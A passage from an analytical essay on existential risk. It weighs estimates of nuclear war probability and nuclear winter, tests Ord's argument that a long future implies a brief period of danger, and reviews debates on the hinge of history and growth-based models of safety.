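His later estimate is about 1 percent per year, with a range of a third of 1 percent to 3 percent. He rules out 10 percent because the world would then have had only about a 1 in 400 chance of avoiding a major nuclear war for 60 years. This is a sound use of the record, because eight decades is long enough to rule out very frequent wars, though not many estimates of extinction risk.

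His case against 0.1 percent is weaker. He assumes that a crisis like the one in 1962 happens about once every 60 years, and doubts that humanity would survive the ten to twenty crises this implies over a thousand years. But if each crisis has a 10 percent chance of ending in war, the yearly rate of war from such crises is only 0.17 percent. The rate gets close to 1 percent only if that chance is near 50 percent or other kinds of incident add a lot of risk. He also estimates how often such crises occur from just one example.

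In October 2022 Hellman judged that the war in Ukraine had raised the risk of nuclear war to about one turn of Russian roulette per year, or 1 in 6. No nuclear war followed in the next three years, but that is only weak evidence against his estimate, because even at 1 in 6 per year the world would have had a 58 percent chance of avoiding one.

Other incidents could raise or lower the estimate. In 1979, American command centres saw what looked like a Soviet missile attack after someone accidentally fed a realistic simulation into the warning system. In 1999, a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order that he thought could lead to fighting with Russian troops. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars. It doesn't turn the list into a probability, because that would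 require judging how close each incident came, and experts disagree. One group of researchers concluded that many past incidents came quite close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais concluded that none has since the Second World War. The paper also cites accounts in which B-59 was never close to launching its torpedo.

Much of the disagreement is about luck. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* argues that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying the rules, and that the world has been lucky. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear crises is itself dangerous. A sceptic could answer that officers' good judgement is part of the system rather than luck. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* makes the more modest point that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war; historians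 still can't agree even on what caused the First World War.

The list of incidents is probably also incomplete. A reader of the forum post *the chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* objected that the United States normally declassifies documents after 25 years, but other nuclear states are less open, so their close calls may be missing. This is a fair reason not to treat a quiet recent record as proof of safety, although we can't tell from it how many incidents are missing.

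A reasonable range for the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war therefore runs from 0.02 percent, Hellman's early lower figure, to 3 percent, his later upper figure. The forecaster Nate Silver has assumed an annual risk of about 0.35 percent for a large nuclear war, which implies a 30 percent chance per century. His figure is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

### Whether a nuclear war could end humanity

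The explosions and fallout from a full-scale nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but they would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The greater danger is nuclear winter. If cities burned fiercely enough, some of the soot would rise above the clouds, where rain couldn't wash it out. It could stay there for years, blocking sunlight and causing crops to fail far from the war.

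Xia and colleagues (2022) used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. These estimates start from assumed amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2019), who modelled the fires themselves, predicted that much less soot would form and spread, with milder effects on the climate.

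The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how cities would burn. If a city has less to burn, or its fires don't grow into firestorms, most of the soot stays low enough for rain to remove it. Reisner and colleagues studied a regional war like one between India and Pakistan, so their work is weaker evidence about a war with thousands of larger weapons. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* but didn't settle it. They found large uncertainties along the chain from explosions to fires, soot, climate and food, including how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

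Most researchers doubt that even the worst of these outcomes would directly cause extinction. If 5 billion people died, about 3 billion would be left. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia are unlikely targets, and the surrounding ocean would make the cold there less severe. Survivors could fish, grow hardier crops and build greenhouses. The cold would kill everyone only if all of these efforts failed everywhere, and nobody has convincingly described how that could happen.

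A permanent collapse of civilisation is harder to rule out, because nobody has seen how people would recover from such a loss, and a pandemic or another disaster might follow the war. Most of the existential risk from nuclear war comes from these possibilities rather than from starvation alone.

### Putting the two parts together

Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war, and that each such war has a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is then 0.01 percent per year, or about 1 in 100 per century. The 1 percent chance per war is only an illustration, so the table also shows the risk if the true figure is ten times lower or higher.

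| Rate of full-scale nuclear war | 0.1% of wars are existential | 1% of wars are existential | 10% of wars are existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% per year | 1 in 50,000 per century | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 3% per year | 1 in 330 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 4 |

The results differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century falls well inside that range. It is consistent with Hellman's rate of 1 percent per year if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause an existential catastrophe, or with the lowest rate if one in twenty would.

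The same multiplication applies to the 1962 crisis. If the crisis had a 10 to 50 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, and such a war had a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the existential risk over those two weeks was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200. That is at least as high as Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years.

### The anthropic shadow

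These estimates rely on there having been no full-scale nuclear war. This record has the same survivorship problem as the natural record, because nobody would be here to count a war that had killed everybody. Philosophers call this the anthropic shadow, and some worry that it makes the years since 1945 look safer than they were.

For nuclear war the effect is probably small, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If nuclear wars happen at a rate of 1 percent per year and 1 percent of them cause extinction, the chance of 81 years without one is 44.5 percent, or 44.8 percent if we count only worlds where people survive. The effect becomes large only if nuclear war usually causes extinction. If half of all nuclear wars killed everyone, 67 percent of surviving worlds would have had no nuclear war. If every nuclear war killed everyone, no surviving world would have had one, and we could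 not use that fact to estimate how often nuclear wars happen.

Thomas's reply about natural risk, that survival is evidence of safety, would apply even in that extreme case. His view is appealing for the nuclear record because people were already here in 1945 and could have made predictions. A physicist that year might have thought it equally likely that humanity was safe or that it had only a 50 percent chance of reaching 2026. On Thomas's reasoning, her granddaughter, seeing people still alive in 2026, should raise the probability that humanity was safe from one half to two thirds. Someone who took survival as given would leave it at one half.

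The models that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for early humans also suggest that the anthropic shadow does little to bias the nuclear record. The bias in those models comes from the time a species needs before it can study its past, and people could already do that in 1945. The main weakness of the nuclear record is that it is short, and correcting for the shadow would not fix that.

### Arsenals and treaties since 1945

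The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s and had fallen to about 12,500 by 2023. The United States then had 5,244 and Russia 5,889, together nearly 90% of the total. Later estimates have stayed a little above 12,000.

The number of warheads has fallen by more than 80 percent, but it is a poor guide to the chance of war. The most dangerous crisis so far came in 1962, when the Soviet Union had less than a tenth of the warheads it would have in 1986. Arsenal size matters more for the second part of the risk, since fewer explosions would start fewer fires. But the remaining stock is still almost four times the size of the first salvo that Bernstein describes for 1962.

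The level of risk also depends on how quickly missiles can be launched. Long-range missiles can arrive about thirty minutes after launch, so each side has kept many of its own ready to fire within ten minutes, before an attack could destroy them. Ord points out that this leaves little time to recognise a false alarm. Deep cuts in the arsenals would not remove this danger if the remaining missiles stayed on alert.

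Most of the treaties that helped reduce the number of warheads are no longer in force. New START, the last one to limit American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026. Its expiry removed a legal limit and the inspections that went with it, though neither country will necessarily build more at once. Hellman lists other dangers that no treaty of this kind covers. India and Pakistan have about 300 warheads between them and fought wars in 1947, 1965, 1971 and 1999.

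The chance of nuclear war was probably highest in 1962, and the damage a war could do was probably greatest in the 1980s. Both were lower in the 1990s and 2000s. The chance of war appears to have risen again since Russia invaded Ukraine, but the possible damage remains well below its peak.

### Recurring war and extinction

If full-scale nuclear wars happen at a rate of 1 percent per year, the chance of avoiding one halves every 69 years. A person born today would have about even odds of reaching old age without seeing such a war. At Silver's 0.35 percent, the chance would still halve about every two centuries. In this sense Hellman has good reason to call the present reliance on deterrence unsustainable, even if his estimate is several times too high.

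But peace can be unsustainable without existential risk being unsustainable. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent per year, about 18 percent of nuclear wars would have to be existential for nuclear weapons alone to produce a risk of 1 in 6 per century. If it is 0.35 percent per year, about half would have to be. Nothing in the research on nuclear winter supports figures that high. If the illustrative 1 percent of nuclear wars were existential, and the chance of war were 1 percent per year, humanity's chance of survival would halve about every 6,900 years, and humanity would probably live through dozens of nuclear wars in that time.

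That calculation treats each war as if it were the first, so the table probably understates the danger of repeated wars. A second war might come while people were still recovering from the first, with less food in store and fewer places untouched. But survivors might disarm, or might lose the ability to build thousands of warheads, and then the rate would fall.

For a short time the risk may have been much higher. If every year had contained a crisis like the one in 1962, with a 10 to 50 percent chance of war, and 1 percent of such wars caused an existential catastrophe, the risk would have been between 10 and 39 percent per century. Humanity couldn't have survived the upper end of that range for long. But there has been only one such crisis in 81 years, and the average nuclear risk over the whole period was probably well below the level at which Ord's conclusion that the danger must be brief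 would follow.

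## Whether a long future implies a brief period of danger

Eight decades with nuclear weapons don't show that present risk is unsustainable, so the case for a high level of risk rests mainly on Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics. The conditional claim, that if humanity has a long future the dangerous period must be brief, rests on them too. Humanity would almost certainly not last 10,000 years at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, so lasting that long would be strong evidence that risk didn't stay that high. But it wouldn't show that risk was ever that high, so it wouldn't show that risk fell early on.

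### Three explanations of a long future

Suppose humanity lasts another 100 centuries and only three hypotheses about the risk are possible. The starting probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Risk per century | Starting probability | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Probability if humanity does last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting danger | 1 in 6 throughout | 60% | 1 in 83 million | Almost zero |
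| Brief danger | 1 in 6 for three centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 57% | 17% |
| Low risk | 1 in 1,000 throughout | 30% | 90% | 83% |

The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of lasting 100 centuries, then divided by the sum of these products for all three hypotheses. Brief danger contributes 0.1 × 0.573 = 0.057, low risk contributes 0.3 × 0.905 = 0.271, and lasting danger contributes almost nothing. Brief danger therefore accounts for 17 percent of the total.

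So someone who learned that humanity would last 10,000 years could rule out lasting danger. But on these figures, they should think it nearly five times as likely that the risk was always low as that it was high and then fell. Survival is slight evidence for low risk over brief danger, because humanity is more likely to survive if it never has to get through three dangerous centuries.

The conditional therefore needs the premise that risk is high now. Ord states this premise when he writes that humanity can't survive many centuries of such risk if he is "even roughly right" about its scale. People who hold the low-risk view reject the premise, so for them a long future doesn't imply a brief period of danger.

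The premise rules out the low-risk hypothesis. If the other two hypotheses keep their relative probabilities, lasting danger starts at 86 percent and brief danger at 14 percent. If humanity then lasts 100 centuries, brief danger is almost certain, and the probability that the danger lasted throughout falls to about 1 in 8 million.

This result also depends on how high the risk is during the dangerous period. Suppose it is 1 in 100 per century, Ord's figure for the twentieth century, instead of 1 in 6, and nothing else changes. Humanity would then have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 centuries of constant danger. If it did survive that long, the danger would still be more likely to have been lasting (70 percent) than brief (30 percent). Brief danger would again become almost certain only if humanity survived much longer, such as 1,000 centuries.

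### A near-certain conditional and an unlikely prediction

Even when the conditional is almost certain, humanity may have little chance of a long future. With the low-risk hypothesis gone, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is only about 8 percent, because humanity almost never survives lasting danger and brief danger has a starting probability of just 14 percent. The prediction that the danger will be brief and safety will follow requires both survival and a fall in risk:

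chance of safety after a brief danger = chance of survival × chance that the danger was brief, given survival

The last factor is almost 1, so the chance of the prediction coming true is also about 8 percent.

Swapping the starting probabilities, so that brief danger has 86 percent and lasting danger 14, raises the chance of lasting 100 centuries to 49 percent, while the conditional remains almost certain. Someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed and someone who gives it even odds can therefore agree about the conditional while disagreeing about how likely the risk is to fall.

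Ord gives humanity about an even chance of fulfilling its potential. To get even odds of lasting 100 centuries in this example, he would have to start out about 87 percent confident that the period of danger will be brief. That confidence has to come from reasons to expect that people will make themselves safer, because the conditional doesn't provide it.

### When the argument would be circular

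The argument becomes circular if someone assumes a long future in order to show that risk will fall. They might reason that humanity has a long future, that a long future is impossible unless risk falls, and that risk will therefore fall. This reasoning is valid, but if risk is high now, the only reason to expect a long future is that risk will fall, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

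The claim that a long future requires a brief period of danger is not evidence that safety is near. Even if risk this high can't last, the period of danger could end in catastrophe rather than safety.

Ord avoids both mistakes. He bases the claim that the danger can't last on his estimate of present risk, and he allows that it may end in safety or in destruction. He gives a separate reason for predicting that humanity will probably make it through, which is that people cause these risks and so can address them. He comes closest to assuming survival when he writes that future historians will name our time and schoolchildren will study it, but on the same page he adds the condition "if we make it that far".

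His reason for optimism is weak by itself, because people may not address a risk even if they can. It also overlaps with his estimate of the danger, because the 1 in 6 figure already allows for people's likely response. This doesn't make the argument circular, but if he is too hopeful about how people will respond, he has both underestimated the present risk and overestimated the chance that it will fall.

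Derek Parfit similarly claimed that humanity will survive the most dangerous time in its history if people act wisely over the coming centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that Parfit doesn't seem to have said whether he expected humanity to survive. So Parfit's claim can't show that safety is coming either.

### What surviving a few centuries would show

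On the figures in the first example, the risk of an existential catastrophe over the first three centuries is the same whether the danger is brief or lasting. People alive in 2326 therefore couldn't tell from having survived those centuries whether the dangerous period was over.

| Centuries survived | Lasting danger | Brief danger | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 8% | 42% |
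| 10 | 21% | 13% | 66% |
| 20 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 17% | 83% |

After three centuries, the probability of brief danger has fallen from 10 to 8 percent, because survival has made low risk more likely. Lasting danger is still the most likely of the three possibilities. Even after ten centuries, its probability is about one in five.

Survivors would also have other evidence, such as which weapons existed and how well defences worked. They might know that the risk had fallen because they had seen what reduced it. Without such evidence, a few centuries of survival would be a poor reason to think it had fallen.

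### How brief the danger must be

Ord expects the dangerous period to last no more than a small number of centuries. In Thorstad's model of the time of perils hypothesis, in *High risk, low reward*, humanity's chance of surviving the period falls quickly as the period gets longer. At his working figure of 20 percent risk per century, the chance is 64 percent for two dangerous centuries, 33 percent for five, 11 percent for ten and about 1 percent for twenty. The value of reducing risk today falls in a similar way. If risk drops to 0.1 percent per century after the period ends, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries when the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 when it lasts ten and 0.4 when it lasts twenty.

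In this model, the risk drops all at once when the dangerous period ends. A gradual decline is more realistic, and then there may be no clear date at which the danger is over. Instead of asking how long the period lasts, we can ask how much risk builds up in total. If r₁ is the risk in the first century, r₂ the risk in the second and so on, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever only if

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

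adds up to a finite number. This is because the chance of surviving n centuries can never be more than e raised to the power −(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ). If the total grows without limit, that chance shrinks to zero. If the total is finite, and catastrophe isn't certain in any one century, the chance of surviving for ever stays above zero.

The forum post *what is existential security* quotes an example from later in Ord's book. If the risk starts at 1 percent per century and falls by a tenth every century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the risks add up to only 10 percent. Humanity then has a just over 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 1 percent, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average.

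Starting from 1 in 6, the speed of the decline makes an enormous difference:

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 83 million | 0 |
| 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, then 1 in 8, and so on | 33% | 5% | 0 |
| Starts at 1 in 6 and halves every ten centuries | 26% | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 6 for three centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 58% | 57% | 0 |
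| Starts at 1 in 6 and halves every century | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A risk that falls every century can still make catastrophe certain in the end if it falls too slowly. If the risk is 1 in 6 in the first century, 1 in 7 in the second, 1 in 8 in the third, and so on, it eventually approaches zero. Yet the chance of surviving the first n centuries is 5/(n + 5), which is about 5 percent for 100 centuries and half a percent for 1,000.

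If the risk halves every ten centuries, humanity probably won't survive the decline, but it might. Even then, the danger wouldn't be brief by Ord's standard, because the risk would stay above 1 percent for about 4,000 years. So a long future doesn't strictly require a short dangerous period, even if risk is high now.

How much this weakens the conditional depends on how likely a slow decline was initially. Humanity is about ten times as likely to survive when the risk halves every century as when it halves every ten centuries. Someone who initially thought the slow decline ten times as likely as the fast one should therefore think the two about equally likely if humanity survives. Technological habits and institutions often change slowly, so that initial view isn't absurd. It is safest to claim only that, if humanity has a long future, the period of danger was probably brief.

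The table also shows that humanity can do well without meeting the condition for surviving forever. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per century would probably still give it a very long future. *What is existential security* gives a more extreme example. Suppose some physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, will end civilisation in a trillion years anyway. If people cut the risk to 1 in 100 trillion per year and never reduced it further, the total risk over that time would be only about 1 percent.

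Ord compares this to a budget. Humanity can take only so much risk over its whole future, and each generation uses up some of it. One century at a risk of 1 in 6 uses up as much as 18 centuries at 1 in 100. Humanity needs to keep the total small, and when risk is very high, the main way to do that is to keep the period short.

### Other ways the danger could end

Ord sees only two ways for the dangerous period to end. In one, people take control of their future and cut the risk to a level they can live with for a very long time. In the other, humanity destroys itself. The arithmetic supports the weaker claim that humanity will almost certainly suffer an existential catastrophe eventually unless the risk falls, and the risk could fall without anyone taking control.

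Ord is right that humanity can't rely on luck forever. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, it would have only a 3 percent chance of surviving twenty centuries. But humanity could survive by luck until the risk falls for another reason.

**One-off transitions.** The most important such reason is that transition risks, which Bostrom calls step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), end on their own once the transition is complete, while state risks accumulate for as long as the dangerous condition lasts.

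Suppose that creating advanced AI carries a 20 percent risk, that it happens once, this century, and that all other dangers add up to 0.1 percent per century. The risk this century is then about 20 percent. If it stayed at that level, humanity would have a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting 100 centuries. Because the AI risk occurs only once, the chance is actually 72 percent, even if nobody becomes wiser or does anything to reduce the risk. The danger would be brief, as the conditional requires, but Ord would be wrong that humanity has to take control or perish.

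According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought the state risks of waiting without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. If so, most of the danger would come from a single event. This matters for Ord too, since AI is the largest risk in his table. However, other dangerous steps could follow. If humanity had to take ten, each with a 20 percent risk, it would have an 11 percent chance of surviving them all. The danger would then pass by itself only if there were few such steps.

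One reason to expect few steps is that invention might slow down or stop. MacAskill argues that growth can't continue at its present rate for long on a historical timescale. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10 million trillion times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He also points to signs that growth in the richest economies is already slowing, and to forecasts that population changes will slow it further this century.

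But if humanity still makes the same inventions, slowing down would lower the risk in each century and leave the total unchanged, unless people used the extra time to prepare. Suppose humanity will eventually make 1,000 major inventions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving them all is 37 percent, whether they take ten centuries or a hundred. Even a complete halt to invention would end the danger only if the state risks from existing technologies were small.

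**A collapse from which humanity recovers.** A war or pandemic might destroy the industries that make dangerous technology possible without destroying humanity's long-term potential, so it wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe. The risk would then fall without anyone having chosen to reduce it. MacAskill thinks recovery would be very likely. People developed farming independently in several parts of the world, and getting from farming to industry took only thousands of years. Survivors wouldn't necessarily lack fuel either. A single American coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle, has 1.2 billion tons of recoverable coal, more than the whole world burned between 1770 and 1830.

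If humanity recovers, though, it can build the same weapons again. Suppose every industrial civilisation lasts three centuries, with a risk of 1 in 6 per century, and then collapses, and that recovery takes 50 centuries. Humanity would have about a one in three chance of lasting a little over 10,000 years, despite never learning to manage its technology. Each dangerous period would be brief, but none would lead to lasting safety. Collapse delays the choice between safety and destruction, possibly for a very long time, but does not remove it.

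A permanent world dictatorship might ban dangerous research, watch everyone and keep the risk of extinction very low. People could survive under it for millions of years. But by Ord's definition, being locked into a failed world is an existential catastrophe because it destroys humanity's potential. This outcome therefore counts as humanity destroying itself rather than as a third option, although "destroys itself" is a strange way to describe a society whose people are still alive.

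"Long future" can mean only that people survive, in which case it is compatible with an existential catastrophe in the next century, such as a permanent dictatorship. It can also mean that humanity keeps its potential, which a permanent dictatorship would prevent. The survival formulas use the second meaning. A dictatorship that fell after 500 years might keep the risk low for a time without ending the danger or destroying humanity's potential.

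The danger could also end and later return. Rethink Priorities describes several futures in which peril isn't simply followed by safety. In one, AI helps humanity through the present danger, but a later one destroys it. In another, AI makes people richer without making them much safer. The report identifies 18 premises that may be needed for a strong version of the story, in which AI ends the danger and makes an enormously valuable future possible, and it considers a low probability for that version reasonable. Some of the premises concern ethics or the value of the future, so this isn't an estimate of the chance that risk will fall. But the list shows that many things must go right for the prediction to hold, while the conditional requires only that risk is high now and the future is long.

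### Whether it is too unlikely that we live at such a time

Another objection applies however dangerous any particular technology is. If humanity has a vast future, it would be a remarkable coincidence for us to live in the few centuries that decide whether it happens. MacAskill uses this idea to argue against what he calls the hinge of history claim, that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later.

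MacAskill begins with the self-sampling assumption, which is that before looking at any evidence about yourself, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Your starting probability of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland, for example, is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your starting probability of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion. He compares this to dealing a royal flush from a shuffled pack three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the probability is 1 in 100 million.

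Evidence could raise the claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, but it would have to be about 10 million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill estimates that this factor is about 3 for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. The arguments for a time of perils are informal and mostly concern future events, so he doubts that they could be millions of times stronger than such a trial.

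He also finds the claim "fishy". If someone deals out a pack of cards in an ordinary jumble, you have no reason to be suspicious, even though that exact order was extremely unlikely. If the cards come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. If we conclude that we live at the most important time ever, we should likewise suspect our reasoning. People notice the importance of events around them more easily than the importance of events far away in time. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and conquer the rival states.

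In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill has changed the claim. Parfit and Ord think the present is important because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity will survive and spread to the stars. If we knew that version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

Mogensen suggests that the claim should require only a vast *expected* number of future people, which is compatible with a serious chance of early extinction. If N is the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come, the starting probability of being among the million most influential is the average value of 1/N. This can be much higher than 1 divided by the average value of N. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people he takes to be alive now are the last, that possibility alone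 makes the starting probability at least 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. This is more than ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

Mogensen is right about the calculation, and it removes MacAskill's objection to the idea that humanity may be close to its end. It gives less support to the prediction that safety will follow. Nearly all of the increase in probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon, where being among the million most influential people is less remarkable because few people come after us. In futures with a trillion trillion people, the starting probability of being among that million is still one in a million trillion.

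But anyone who expects such a future already has to accept an extraordinary coincidence. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion are to come, we are among the first 100 billion, and a random person would have only a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being that early. Once we know we are this early, it is less surprising that we should also live at an unusually important time. MacAskill accepts much of this. He thinks that living on a single planet, during exceptionally fast growth, is good evidence that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he doesn't see a strong reason to single out the present century.

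Ord has proposed a different starting point, a standard formula called a Jeffreys prior. In its simplest use, if something hasn't happened in n periods, its chance of happening in the next is 1 in 2n + 2. After 2,000 centuries, this gives about a 1 in 4,000 chance of a decisive event in the coming century, which ordinary evidence could overcome. MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on how one defines a period. If each period is 7.7 billion lives instead of a century, humanity has been through only about 13 periods, and the chance rises to 1 in 28. This criticism is fair, but MacAskill's tiny figure also depends on a choice of starting point, so it is hard to be confident in that figure too.

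MacAskill also argues that people's influence has grown with their knowledge and will probably keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks and could have done nothing about them. Mogensen points out that such growth makes the present the most influential time so far, which is itself unlikely by MacAskill's own rule. He also finds the line between spending and investing too unclear to support the comparison. For example, if a person in 1600 had changed people's values for centuries, it isn't obvious whether that would have been spending or investing.

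The more important problem with applying MacAskill's argument to Ord's is that a period can be dangerous without being influential. If the risk this century were 1 in 6 and nobody could reduce it, people today would have little influence in MacAskill's sense. They might also have less influence than their descendants because they know less. MacAskill says it isn't clear that the time of perils view makes the present as extraordinary as does the view that advanced AI will soon permanently lock in humanity's values. His argument is a good reason to check claims about our own importance especially carefully, but it doesn't show that the risk from an engineered pathogen or an AI system is low, because that depends on what the pathogen or system can do.

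## What could bring the risk down and keep it down

Anyone who predicts that safety will follow the danger has to explain what would cause a very large fall in risk. Cutting Thorstad's working figure of 20 percent per century to 0.1 percent means dividing it by 200, and cutting Ord's 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000, his figure for natural risk, means dividing it by nearly 1,700.

The risk also has to stay low. Suppose people hold it at 0.1 percent in nine of every ten centuries but let it return to 20 percent in the tenth. Humanity would have about a 10 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries, compared with about 90 percent if people kept the risk at 0.1 percent throughout.

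Writers have suggested four things that might achieve this: greater wisdom, economic growth, settlements on other planets, and advanced AI.

### Growing wiser

Sagan warned that humanity would destroy itself if it kept gaining power without gaining wisdom, but the danger alone is no reason to expect that wisdom will come. Ord describes how it might develop. He treats humanity as a single young agent and hopes it will mature by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack. For example, a country can plan its pension system 50 years ahead even if few of its citizens plan that far ahead themselves.

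In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains in any detail why people would become much wiser, or how that would cut the risk so far and so soon. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect prejudice to decline and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this reasonable, but thinks such familiar trends are far too weak to end the danger.

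A country that acts alone counts only the benefits of safety to its own people, while a united humanity would count the benefits to everyone. In Thorstad's example, a country has 5 percent of the world's population, so unity raises its stake in safety twentyfold. He treats this as the maximum increase because he says many countries have at least that share. Only India and China do, with about 17 percent each, so their stake would rise only about sixfold. The stake of the United States, which has about 4 percent, would rise about 24-fold, and that of smaller countries would rise more.

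As a government's stake in preventing a catastrophe grows, the risk falls by a smaller factor than the stake rises. Suppose that doubling what the government spends on safety halves the risk. If its stake rose twentyfold, it would do best to spend about 4.5 times as much (the square root of 20), which would cut the risk by the same factor.

But Thorstad considers only how much each country would gain from safety. Unity could also end the rivalry that leads countries to build dangerous weapons and race to develop new technology. The risk of war between great powers might then fall by far more than a factor of twenty. Unity would do less to reduce the risk from a small group with an engineered pathogen.

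Thorstad also doubts that governments will become patient enough to bring the risk down. Some countries have appointed commissioners or set up citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and these have drawn more attention to climate change. But voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

He accepts that several virtues together might reduce the risk enough. Three independent improvements that each cut the risk to a sixth would bring it from 20 percent to just under 0.1 percent. Nobody has yet given a good reason to expect even one improvement of that size.

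### Becoming rich enough to pay for safety

Economic growth might reduce the risk even if people became no wiser and cared no more about the distant future. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models a society that divides its workers and scientists between producing goods to consume and producing safety. The risk in any year is

δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

- δ is the probability of an existential catastrophe per year.
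- k is a constant that sets the overall level of risk.
- C is total consumption, which raises the risk.
- H is the total amount of safety goods, such as pollution controls, arms treaties and laboratory protection.
- ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk. If ε is 0.4, then 1 percent more consumption means about 0.4 percent more risk.
- β measures how strongly safety goods lower the risk in the same way.

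In his example, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. If consumption and safety both double, the risk rises by about 7 percent. To keep the risk steady when consumption doubles, people would have to produce about 2.5 times as much safety.

People become more willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. Aschenbrenner assumes that when a person's consumption doubles, each additional dollar is worth only a little over a third as much to them. Staying alive to enjoy what they have then matters more to them than having more. In his simulation, about 95 percent of workers today produce consumption goods, and the risk is about 0.1 percent per year. The risk keeps rising for a while because safety grows too slowly to offset the growth in consumption. Then society moves more workers into safety, and later more scientists, and the risk falls towards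 zero.

On a graph, this path looks like an upside-down U. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve, in which countries pollute more as they industrialise and clean up once they are rich. Thorstad thinks that this effect will be too slow to prevent serious harm from climate change, but that it may prevent the most extreme warming.

Some evidence suggests that richer societies put more into safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and a sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But the health figures are weak evidence about existential risk, because people who buy medical care mostly protect themselves, while someone who pays to prevent a global catastrophe gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

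In some versions of the model, catastrophe is certain. Aschenbrenner assumes that new ideas get harder to find, so safety technology can keep improving only if the population, and so the number of researchers, keeps growing. But a larger population also produces a larger and more dangerous economy. If ε is far enough above β, the danger grows faster than research can reduce it, even when nearly everyone works on safety. With a low estimate of the returns to research, this happens if ε is 0.75 and β is below 0.5. Aschenbrenner calls this case "surprisingly possible". His assumption of steady population growth is doubtful, because leading forecasts show the world's population eventually shrinking.

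#### Technology instead of consumption

Thorstad considers the growth model one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he thinks it is wrong to treat consumption as the cause of risk. People who think the risk is high mostly worry about AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances, whether or not people consume more. Technology also contributes to safety, so results that Aschenbrenner proved for consumption may not hold for technology.

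Moving workers and scientists into safety work doesn't always make people safer. More labour can't stop a large asteroid without technology to deflect it. Ord and others think developing this technology could be a mistake, since someone might use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

Aschenbrenner later rewrote the model with the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. In the new version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make technology itself the source of danger:

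δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also determines the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying for systems that detect new diseases. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β now measures how strongly the risk depends on x.

In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles. If people consume no more than before and put the whole gain into safety, both x and the risk halve. People could also consume about 41 percent more while keeping the risk steady.

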